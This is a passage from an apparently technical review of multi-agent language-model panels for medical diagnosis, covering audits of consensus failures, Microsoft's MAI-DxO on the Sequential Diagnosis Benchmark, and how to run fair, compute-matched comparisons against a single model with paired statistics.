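The published version, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, also compared three teams and counted a run as correct if either of the final two diagnoses was right. A team with only the two juniors and the recorder was correct in 51 of 80 runs. Adding a subject expert raised this to 55, and instead adding the senior doctor who discussed biases raised it to 61. Adding a single critic was therefore enough to get most of the improvement.

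The starting score of zero was partly due to the study's design. The first agent had instructions to make quick assumptions, and the case summaries stopped where the original doctors had gone wrong. Three doctors who read the same summaries gave a correct first answer in 13 of 48 attempts.

Cases like these can show that a discussion sometimes corrects a wrong diagnosis. They can't show a general gain, because the panel has no correct first diagnosis to lose. Let a be the share of first diagnoses that are right, s the share of those that the discussion spoils, and r the share of wrong ones that it corrects. Then:

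accuracy after discussion = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

In this study a is zero, so the results can't be used to estimate s. If a were 0.8 and r were the 0.71 that Ke and colleagues reported, the discussion would help only if it turned fewer than 18% of the correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In practice, r would probably be lower, since a model that wasn't told to rush would make fewer errors that a second look can easily fix.

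A similar problem affects Coburn and colleagues' finding that their panel helps most on hard cases. They defined the hardest quarter of cases as those on which the single model scored worst, and the panel raised F1 on those cases from 0.21 to 0.36. Almost any second attempt would score better on cases chosen because the first attempt went badly. In the easiest quarter, the panel's precision fell by 8.3 points.

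### How errors survive a discussion

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for failures in the transcripts themselves. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, covered 14,400 runs of six frameworks, including MedAgents, MDAgents and MAC, with backbone models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. An auditor model checked each run for ten kinds of failure. Eight of them were:

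| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats its first view without re-examining the case | 98.4% |
| A specialist agent gives no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The decision relies on an agent's title | 28.8% |
| The system contradicts its conclusion from an earlier round | 18.5% |
| An agent states a finding that the case doesn't support | 16.6% |
| Conflicting claims remain unresolved | 9.3% |
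| Agents reach the same answer for incompatible reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because one repetition anywhere in a discussion was enough to count, and an agent that is right has good reason to repeat itself. Most cases have no correct minority to override, so the last figure is less reassuring than it could seem. It rose to 17–19% in the second and third rounds, which only disputed cases reach in several of the frameworks.

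All the rates are approximate. When medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's decisions, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found six failures among the 200 cases it had cleared.

The transcripts also show how these failures happen. In one case, an agent acting as a radiologist correctly saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two other agents called them normal and the panel followed the majority. In another, two specialists held to their answer about a pelvic scan, but the summarising agent sided with the third because it was titled radiologist, although all three were the same model.

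A discussion can also lose a key finding. One question was about a study comparing two ways to guide a needle into a neck vein. The methods worked equally well in 188 patients, and one was better only in the other 52. The first analysis applied the result for the 52 to everyone. A reviewing agent then repeated that result without mentioning the other 188.

False findings can spread in the same way. In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image chose the right answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Later agents built on this description, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer. Another round of discussion is unlikely to fix an error like this unless someone looks at the original image again.

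### Hints from outside the panel

A person using the system can also mislead it. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, using simulated consultations based on MedQA cases. A doctor agent talked to a patient agent for up to ten turns and then to a specialist agent for up to five. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. No people took part, and a scripted agent that knew the correct diagnosis made the "human" suggestions.

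The team inserted each suggestion where the doctor agent's diagnosis had changed sharply between turns. Accuracy was 50% without a suggestion. Naming the right category of disease raised it to 56%, and adding a reason raised it to 60%. A wrong category lowered accuracy to 48%, with or without a reason. Wrong suggestions also led to more tests and more disagreement between the doctor and the specialist, while correct ones sometimes made the doctor agent stop too early.

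In a subset of 25 cases, a wrong suggestion during the patient's interview lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%, or seven fewer correct answers. The true size of the effect is very uncertain, partly because starting accuracy ranged from 19% to 60% across the subsets. One table gives a starting accuracy of 19.0% for 25 cases, but no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage.

The agents sometimes recovered from a wrong suggestion. In one consultation, the doctor agent called the suggested diagnosis, viral encephalitis (a brain infection), an important possibility. It then noticed that the patient was rigid, sweating and taking haloperidol, and moved towards the correct diagnosis, a dangerous reaction to that drug.

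### What to log

A record of the final answer and the final vote would miss nearly all of these failures. To find them, a builder needs to save what each agent received and what it wrote in every round:

| Failure | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Each agent's vote before it sees the others' opinions, and again after every round | A vote changes without any new evidence |
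| Correct minority voted down | The minority's diagnosis and evidence, and the reason for rejecting them | The reason is only a vote count or a job title |
| Lost finding | The findings in the original case and in every summary | An abnormal result disappears from a summary |
| False finding or misleading hint | Who introduced each claim, in which round and from what source | The claim has no match in the patient's record |

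An ordinary program can check for most of these signs, although matching findings that agents have reworded may need a model. Builders can also test the log by planting an error in one agent's output and checking whether the log shows where it went.

The first votes are probably the most valuable item to save, and saving them adds almost no overhead. In Nguyen Van and colleagues' test on MedQA, a panel's unanimous final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time when the first votes had also been unanimous, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had been split two to one. A doctor who sees only the final vote can't tell which of these happened.

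A system can also use the first votes to decide which cases to send to a doctor. When Qwen3-32B answered only the 80% of questions with the most agreement, 10.2% of its answers were wrong if agreement was measured from the first votes, and 15.5% if it was measured from the votes after discussion. Skipping the discussion whenever the first three votes agreed reduced the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7, and changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points.

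## A complete system at work: Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

MAI-DxO combines a hypothesis generator, a test chooser, a critic, a cost check and a consistency check, but has no literature search or specialist agents. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described it in a June 2025 preprint, and *Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, Lapid (2026) reported for Reuters that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A builder deciding whether to divide the work needs to compare MAI-DxO instead with the same language model working alone.

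### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 consecutive case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to tumour-induced low blood sugar in a newborn.

A case starts with a two- or three-sentence description of a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his chest imaging and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The diagnostician, either a doctor or a model, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a single diagnosis.

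A model called the gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the questions and supplies the test results. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians wrote. It refuses vague requests, so a diagnostician has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It doesn't interpret results or give hints. If one finding would settle the diagnosis by itself, the gatekeeper releases it only when the diagnostician orders the exact test for it.

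In early trials, doctors and models often asked for information that the published case didn't include. The gatekeeper replied "Not Available", from which they could infer that they were on the wrong track, and this discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. It now invents a result that is consistent with the rest of the case, and the diagnostician can't tell it from a recorded one. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, both recorded and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and decided after discussion that none gave away the diagnosis.

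The judge model is OpenAI's o3, which has the full case and a five-point scale written by physicians:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis as the reference, or a more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong, so treatment would be largely the same |
| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error about the cause or site, or with an unrelated diagnosis added |
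| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance, which would send the investigation in the wrong direction |
| 1 | Completely wrong and likely to lead to harmful care |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. To check the judge, Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge on five. Since o3 was also MAI-DxO's backbone model in the main 2025 tests, the judge might have favoured its own wording, but the physicians thought it had been too strict in four of the five.

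The scale penalises extra diagnoses, so SDBench tests only a system's top diagnosis. MAI-DxO keeps a list of three diseases as it works, but the benchmark doesn't score that list. SDBench therefore can't show whether the panel helps with the differential, the task on which Rao and colleagues found models weakest.

The other measure is cost. Each visit costs $300, however many questions the diagnostician asks. Ordering a test ends the visit, so going back to the patient to ask more costs another $300. For each test, a language model converts the order into standard US billing codes, and the system looks them up in a large health system's 2023 price list. The lookup works for over 98% of orders, and a model estimates the price of the rest. The team treats these figures as rough approximations, since prices vary between hospitals and the figures leave out travel, delay and discomfort.

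### One round of MAI-DxO

In each round, the model takes on five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring and contradictory evidence, and suggests tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
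- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist silently checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees on one action. It can ask up to five questions, order up to three tests, or give a diagnosis if its certainty is above a threshold. The gatekeeper's reply starts the next round. The cycle is much like the one in Gorry's 1967 program, except that the model estimates which test would be most informative without a separate program to calculate the expected information gain.

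An optional budget tracker, which is a separate call to a language model, estimates the price of each proposed test and the total spent so far. The panel can cancel a test after seeing its price.

Nori and colleagues made five versions of the system by switching parts on and off. One gives a diagnosis from the opening sentences alone. Another asks questions but orders no tests. The budgeted version has the tracker and a spending limit, and the standard version has neither. The ensemble runs the standard version several times independently, and another panel then picks the best diagnosis. Its cost includes every test ordered in any run, counted once.

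### One model in five roles

A single language model plays all five doctors, though much of the press coverage suggested otherwise. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes "multiple AI agents that work together", and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes several agents questioning the patient and debating possible diagnoses. Microsoft's own wording makes this mistake easy to make. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a "virtual panel of physicians with diverse diagnostic approaches", and the preprint refers to deliberation between "sets of agents". 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), another Chinese account, correctly explains that one model plays all five roles.

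The roles may not be separate calls to that model. In the team's published transcript, comments from several of the doctors appear as short lines inside one message, so the model seems to write the whole discussion in a single reply. If so, Dr. Challenger is criticising a list that the same model wrote a few lines earlier, and there are no independent first votes to save. The ensemble is the only version in which separate panels reach their own conclusions before anyone combines them.

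### A published case, step by step

The transcript covers a case that the journal published on 26 June 2025. Microsoft ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, so the model can't have learned the answer from the published article. It went as follows:

1. The opening describes a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue at the back of her abdomen, in her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels.
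2. The panel asks 15 questions in three batches. It learns, among other things, that she has been very thirsty and passing a lot of urine.
3. It ranks IgG4-related disease first. This is an immune disorder that can thicken tissue. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare overgrowth of immune cells called histiocytes, is second, and lymphoma is third.
4. Dr. Challenger points out that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but agrees that a blood test for IgG4 is quicker and cheaper. The panel orders that and two sets of routine blood tests.
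5. The IgG4 level is normal. Erdheim-Chester disease moves to first place and IgG4-related disease drops to third.
6. The panel orders a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation called BRAF V600E. All three results fit Erdheim-Chester disease.
7. The panel gives that diagnosis. An automatic message asks whether it is sure and suggests considering alternatives and further tests. It repeats the diagnosis, which is correct.

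A test result changed the ranking, as it should, and Dr. Challenger's objection had little to do with it. Dr. Stewardship approved every test in both rounds. The messages list the diseases in order but give no probabilities, so a reader can't check how much each result changed a disease's likelihood.

One of the 15 questions was whether the woman had recently had any scans and what they found. The gatekeeper gave the findings from two CT scans and an MRI, although its rules withhold imaging until the diagnostician orders it. Ordering those scans would have added to the bill, but the flat $300 visit fee covered the question. Asking about earlier results is good medicine, but some of MAI-DxO's savings could come from getting results this way instead of paying for the tests. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system in the *Science*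 study also asked for more of the patient's background before choosing tests.

### The hand-sanitizer case

The preprint's main example of cost savings is the case of a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal who became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

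Inside MAI-DxO, the same model inferred from the timing that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it. Tests for toxic alcohols then found raised acetone, which the body makes from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitizers. The panel gave the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795, of which tests made up $495 if it needed only one visit.

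Nearly all of the $2,636 difference came from one idea in the first round, which Nori and colleagues credit to Dr. Hypothesis. The benefit came from a broader first list of possible diagnoses rather than from a debate that corrected a bad list. It also depended on an honest answer about drinking sanitizer. A real patient might deny it, and the doctor would then have to decide whether to order the alcohol tests anyway.

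The *Science* paper has a similar example, which 字母榜 recounts. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet containing little fruit, measured the patient's vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

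The team chose the sanitizer case after reading cases where MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed. They found that in those cases MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis, while o3 alone seemed to anchor on its first impression. But because the team picked examples in which the roles helped, these examples can't show how often the roles help in general.

### Results in the 2025 preprint

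These were the main results with o3 as the backbone model, along with those for GPT-4o and the doctors:

| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, one budgeted setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, standard | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

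The standard version's 3.3-point lead over o3 was not statistically significant, but its reduction in cost was, and so was the ensemble's lead. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained more.

The team kept the 56 newest cases hidden until it had finished designing the system. Most of these appeared after the models' training cutoffs, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score. The comparison with doctors is a little uneven because the doctors saw only these 56 cases, while the table gives the models' scores for all 304. This doesn't favour the models, though, since they tended to do better on the 56.

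### Results in *Science*

The later version mainly uses GPT-5. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian report on the paper, gives most of the following figures for the journal cases, and 字母榜 gives the cost for GPT-5 alone:

| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with reference sources | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
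| MAI-DxO, no budget | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

MAI-DxO scored 4.3 points higher than GPT-5 alone, a difference of about 13 of the 304 cases. Doctors without reference sources scored 22.3%, so looking things up appears to have added about 14 points to doctors' scores, more than three times what the panel added to GPT-5's.

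The effect on cost is much larger. With the tighter budget, MAI-DxO was about as accurate as GPT-5 alone and spent less than a sixth as much. According to IT之家, Microsoft says the system costs between a third and a half of what doctors spend. That roughly describes the budgeted versions, but the version that reached 83.2% accuracy spent 15% more than the doctors did, so no version in the table combines that accuracy with that saving.

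The version without a budget costs $3,190 more per patient than the $2,241 version and correctly diagnoses about seven more of the 304 cases. That is roughly $139,000 in tests for each extra correct diagnosis, although the seven-case difference could easily be larger or smaller in another sample. Whether the extra tests are worth the money depends on what those seven patients have, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

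The *Science* study also added 325 emergency-department records from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency counterpart of the MIMIC-IV hospital dataset. ICT&health reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 46.8% for generalist physicians. Without a score for GPT-5 alone on the same records, it is unclear what the panel adds on more ordinary cases.

### How much the roles contribute

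Most of the accuracy comes from the backbone model. Antipov bases this conclusion on GPT-5's score of 78.9% on its own, and IT之家 reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with models from several companies and got the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Nori and colleagues argued in 2025 that the roles give weaker models a structure they lack and make stronger ones more disciplined about which tests to order. Their results fit this explanation, since weaker models gained more accuracy, while the main benefit for o3 was lower cost. They also see an advantage in a design that works with any model, because a hospital could keep it when a new model comes out. But a builder who already has a strong model should expect only a modest gain in accuracy.

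Even that gain may not come from the division into roles, because the single model had much less guidance. Its prompt is a few lines long, with the format for questions and tests and the instruction "Make sure to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis." It doesn't mention prices, listing alternative diagnoses or looking for contrary evidence. The team wanted a plain format that would treat all models alike. That is fair for comparing models with each other, but it is a weak baseline for a system that physicians helped to design and the team refined on 248 cases.

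MAI-DxO's instructions probably also contain useful advice that doesn't depend on having a panel. In the published transcript, Dr. Stewardship approves a biopsy under a "tissue-proof rule", which the published descriptions of the five roles don't mention. A single model with the same rule might have ordered the same biopsy. MAI-DxO also uses a message to check whether the panel is sure of its diagnosis. A similar message could help a single model, but the baseline prompt has nothing like it.

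The cost comparison has a similar weakness. MAI-DxO had instructions to order no more than three tests at a time, and the baseline prompt set no limit. The team's only ablation suggests that this could matter a great deal. On the 56 newest cases, they compared the usual batches with a version that made one request at a time. Both got 83.9% right, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, a saving of 21% with the same five roles. Waiting for each result before ordering the next test makes some tests unnecessary. An instruction to order fewer tests at once might therefore have reduced o3's $7,850 bill without any panel. (The team kept the batches because clinicians considered them more realistic. Patients would rather give blood once than three times.)

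The preprint reports no test of the system with individual roles removed, and the press accounts of the *Science* paper don't mention one. The published figures therefore don't show whether Dr. Challenger improves the diagnosis or whether Dr. Stewardship is responsible for the savings. The hand-sanitizer case suggests that Dr. Hypothesis matters most, but it is only one hand-picked example.

Two fairly cheap experiments would help show whether the separate roles matter. One would remove each role in turn and run the same cases. The other would give a single model one plain list of instructions: keep three diagnoses, look for evidence against the first, check prices, order at most three tests and confirm the answer. If that model also reached 83%, the job titles would be unnecessary. It is also unclear how much the ensemble gains from making several attempts at each case, because the preprint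 doesn't compare it with o3 using the same amount of compute.

The emergency records leave all of this unresolved, because a system can do well on new patients without anyone knowing which part of it is responsible.

### Generalists working alone

Most hospitals wouldn't leave these journal cases to one generalist. Of the 21 doctors in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They were told to finish as many cases as possible, and each completed about 36, or roughly seven hours of work. They couldn't consult a colleague, a textbook or a search engine, and the best of them got 41% of their cases right.

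Nori and colleagues concede most of this objection. They call the physicians' results a first approximation and say it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master such a range of cases. They had banned search engines because the published cases are online and some search engines show AI-generated answers. They also ask whether a system like this should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Their best argument is that many patients, especially in remote and poorly funded areas, have no such team. For those patients, a single generalist is a reasonable comparison, though a system for a rural clinic would also have to work with the few tests available there.

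The *Science* study partly addressed the problem by letting one group of doctors look things up. Antipov reports that they had reference material and the internet. Some could therefore have found the original article, but their average of 36.1% suggests that few did.

The objection applies less to the emergency records, because generalists and emergency doctors see patients like these every day. MAI-DxO's lead was still large on these cases, at 34 points, compared with 47 on the journal cases. However, the doctors again worked alone and from text. Emergency doctors normally see and examine the patient, and much of their job is deciding who is in danger and who can go home, which a score for the final diagnosis doesn't measure.

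Some of the data needed to compare MAI-DxO with specialists may already exist. The journal's case conferences include an expert who discusses the case, and the INTERNIST-1 team used those experts as a benchmark in 1982. Scoring the experts in the 304 newer cases with the same judge would take very little work. The comparison would favour the experts, who start with much more information than MAI-DxO does, but it would give some idea of how 83% compares with specialist performance.

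### Invented test results

Twelve of the gatekeeper's 21 answers in the published transcript are labeled "synthetic", but the diagnostician isn't shown the label. These answers include the normal IgG4 level that changed the ranking, the biopsy findings and the leg X-rays. Dr. Test-Chooser had written that matching areas of dense bone in both legs would strongly suggest Erdheim-Chester disease, and the gatekeeper, which had access to the diagnosis, then reported that finding. The mutation result came from the real case, so at least one of the panel's reasons for its answer was genuine.

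The team argues that answering "Not Available" would have been worse than inventing a result, because it is itself a clue. The physicians who reviewed the answers also found none that gave away the diagnosis. But they were checking for leaks, interpretations, and results from tests that nobody had ordered, and an invented result can pass all of those checks and still be cleaner than a real one.

Real tests miss diseases, raise false alarms and give ambiguous results. In the earlier chest-pain example, the CT angiogram had an expected information gain of 0.61 bits, while a scan that was never wrong would have 0.99. If the results the gatekeeper invents are as clear as those of a perfect scan, a diagnostician who orders the right test gets a clear answer more often than a hospital doctor would. This would raise every diagnostician's accuracy, especially for those who order the most specific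 tests. The comparison between MAI-DxO and the same model alone is probably more reliable than the 83% figure, because both systems use the same gatekeeper.

The emergency records are unlikely to remove this problem. 字母榜 describes the simulated results as a general feature of SDBench. An emergency record also usually covers fewer tests than a journal case, so the gatekeeper may have to invent more results. Microsoft could measure the effect by separating the runs in which an invented result changed the leading diagnosis from those in which only recorded results changed it.

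### Healthy patients and ordinary illnesses

None of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy patient or symptoms that turn out to be harmless. Like RareBench, the set therefore favours a system that always proposes an unusual diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives and didn't know whether the gains would extend to common conditions.

The results on the emergency set address the second of these doubts fairly well, at least in simulation. MAI-DxO scored only 2.9 points lower on the emergency records than on the journal cases, so its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on rare diseases. The emergency records also come from clinical care rather than teaching cases.

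The test set probably measures false alarms less well. ICT&health describes it as admission records, which suggests that it includes few or no patients whom the hospital examined and sent home. For someone with chest pain and nothing seriously wrong, the best outcome is a couple of cheap tests and some reassurance. A proper test would include many such patients and count unnecessary scans and biopsies as well as wrong diagnoses.

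Both sets also leave out much of a doctor's work. Antipov points out that the system didn't examine anyone, read medical images itself or cope with incomplete answers from patients, and that the study didn't assess treatment or what happened to patients afterwards. All 15 authors work at Microsoft and own shares in the company, and no outside group has repeated the results. Microsoft's next step is a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

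## Testing whether a panel beats a single model

A panel can look very useful or quite useless depending on the instructions that the single model receives. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBoard*, gave 200 MedQA questions to DeepSeek-V3, alone and as the model behind three panels:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 77.5% |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 87.3% |
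| Majority vote among several step-by-step answers | 89.9% |
| MDAgents panel | 78.8% |
| ColaCare panel | 84.7% |
| MedAgents panel | 85.3% |

MedAgents scored nearly eight points higher than the direct answer, but lower than the same model reasoning step by step, and lower still than the majority vote. Comparing MedAgents only with the direct answer would have suggested a sizeable benefit from using a panel.

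Compared with a single model that answers directly, a panel has longer instructions, uses more tokens, makes more attempts at the question, and can sometimes search for evidence. Any of these differences could raise accuracy without specialist roles or discussion.

### A fair test

A fair test keeps the backbone model, the cases and the judge the same throughout, and adds one ingredient at a time:

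| Version | What it adds | What a rise in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One short prompt | Nothing | |
| One well-written prompt | The panel's advice, tools and retrieved passages | The advice or the information helps |
| Repeated answers with a vote | As much compute as the panel uses | Extra attempts help |
| Separate roles, no discussion | A different role for each answer | The roles help |
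| Full panel | Agents read and answer each other | The interaction helps |

If most of the gain appears by the third row, a builder can get it without a panel. A discussion among agents with identical instructions is also worth running, since roles might matter only during discussion. Whoever writes the prompts should put as much effort into the single model's prompt as into the panel's, and tune both on cases that aren't in the test.

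The repeated answers put to a vote must be able to vary, unlike those in CAMP's test. In open diagnosis, a program also has to recognise different names for the same disease before it counts votes. In sequential diagnosis, each attempt may order different tests, so the cost must include the tests from every attempt.

Equal compute can mean equal calls, tokens or money, and the choice matters because agents repeatedly reread the case and each other's opinions. In one setting of *AI Consilium*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read about 55,300 tokens per case and wrote 9,900. If the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 1,500 for a single answer, the panel would use as many tokens in total as about 19 single answers, but only as many written tokens as about 7. Matching the money spent is a reasonable compromise, but showing accuracy at several budgets is better.

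*STAGE-Med* (2026) reports that its panel was 44.4% more accurate than MedAgents in relative terms while using 21% more tokens, and attributes the gain to the collaborative design rather than the extra tokens. Because MedAgents is also a panel, this comparison doesn't show whether a panel beats a single model. The paper's figures also imply that MIRA, a single agent built by Ferber and colleagues, was about 12% more accurate than MedAgents in relative terms.

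If the panel still does better, an ablation can show which parts matter. *HeartAgent* (2026) tested a system for diagnosing heart disease by removing agents and sources of information separately. Top-3 accuracy on MIMIC cases fell by a relative 9.5% without the generalist agent and 4.9% without the specialist reviewer. It also fell by 9.5% without the curated knowledge base, which a single model could have used just as well.

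Removing an agent also removes its model calls, so any drop in performance may come from having less compute. A better control replaces the agent with a plain second reading of the case that uses the same number of tokens. To test whether interaction between agents helps, a builder can keep every agent and every call but hide each agent's opinions from the others.

### Counting the cases gained and lost

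In Microsoft's *Science* study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 13 more of the 304 journal cases correctly than GPT-5 did alone. That is a net figure. The panel might have corrected 33 of GPT-5's mistakes and spoiled 20 of its correct diagnoses, or corrected 15 and spoiled 2. Both of these invented breakdowns match the published percentages:

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 220 | 238 |
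| Only the panel right | 33 | 15 |
| Only the single model right | 20 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 31 | 49 |
| Net gain | 13 cases | 13 cases |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −0.4 to 8.9 points | 1.7 to 6.9 points |
| p-value | 0.07 | 0.002 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where exactly one system is right. If the panel alone is right in b cases and the single model alone in c cases, then:

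χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

This gives 169/53 = 3.2 with many disagreements and 169/17 = 9.9 with few. The test treats each disagreement like a coin toss. Getting 33 heads and 20 tails is only mildly surprising, but 15 heads and 2 tails would be very unlikely with a fair coin. (An exact version of the test gives 0.10 and 0.002.)

Readers can't run this test from the two accuracy figures alone. Treating the results as if they came from two different sets of patients gives a p-value of about 0.18 for both breakdowns, which is too high for either. Papers therefore need to report the paired counts or the result for every case. The counts also matter clinically, because a system that turns 20 correct diagnoses into wrong ones needs different safeguards from one that does this to 2.

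The number of disagreements also determines how large a test has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 750 cases if disagreements were as common as in the first breakdown, and roughly 240 if they were as rare as in the second. The ablation in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* used 30 cases, so it could detect only very large effects.

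A model often answers the same case differently on a second attempt, so some disagreements between the panel and the single model come from this variation rather than from the panel. Running the single model twice on each case and counting the cases where its answer changes would show how many such disagreements to expect.

Without web search, HeartAgent's accuracy with Llama 3.3 fell from 60.0% to 57.6%. The paper marks this drop as statistically significant using a Mann–Whitney test, which is meant for independent groups. That result is puzzling, because the published confidence intervals suggest that an ordinary comparison of independent groups would give a p-value of about 0.4. A paired test would have been the natural choice, since every version diagnosed the same patients.

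### Equal budgets outside medicine

Tran and Kiela (2026) ran one of the more careful compute-matched comparisons in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested a single model against five multi-agent designs, including a debate and a set of parallel roles, and gave each the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions were non-medical and required chaining several facts together, such as finding a film's director and then the town where that director was born.

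With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the average score over four models and two sets of questions was 41.8% for the single model and 38.8% for the best multi-agent design. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Multi-agent designs did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could barely reason within that limit.

They also published paired counts for 1,175 questions, comparing the single model with a team that worked through each question in steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single model got 124 questions right that the team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72 (McNemar's test, p of about 0.0002). With Qwen3-30B, the counts were 96 and 60 (p of about 0.004).

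On the 72 questions that only the team got right, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning 41.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the single model. Overall, the team considered more possibilities but was more likely to drift away from the question. In differential diagnosis, a panel might therefore produce a better list but a worse first choice, which is one reason to score both.

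Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let C be everything the single model can read, M the messages that agents write from it, and Y the correct answer. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a patient's record can't contain more information about the diagnosis than the record itself, and it may leave out something important. An ideal reader would therefore diagnose at least as accurately from the full record as from the summary.

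Real models aren't ideal readers, though. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, the team did better than the single model. When they added irrelevant sentences, which seems closer to the mess in a real hospital record, the single model stayed ahead. The random-token result is therefore weak evidence that panels would help with long, messy records.

### Questions chosen for their difficulty

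Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about agents. Their benchmark, originally called MedAgentsBench, has 862 multiple-choice questions from eight medical datasets. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini then scored:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
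| One direct answer | 27.8% |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 32.7% |
| Several personas | 34.1% |
| MDAgents panel | 35.1% |

The panel scores 7.3 points higher than a single model answering directly, but asking that model to reason step by step closes two-thirds of the gap. The remaining 2.4 points amount to about 20 questions.

Even this lead may overstate the panel's advantage, because o3-mini itself seems to have been among the models whose mistakes defined the hard questions. If questions were chosen partly because o3-mini's direct answers were wrong, almost any other method would look better on them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say they reduced it by using a varied group of models.

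The difficulty may also explain why the panel did better here than in MedAgentBoard. Voting helps less when most individual answers are wrong, and Shao and colleagues found that it didn't consistently improve on a single step-by-step answer. The panel was therefore compared with a weaker baseline.

The choice of underlying model mattered more than the panel. GPT-4o scored between 25% and 30% inside various agent frameworks, while o3-mini answering directly scored 27.8% at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. These models date from early 2025, but it still makes sense for builders to check how well a better single model would do for the same money before paying for a panel.

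### Second opinions from recent models

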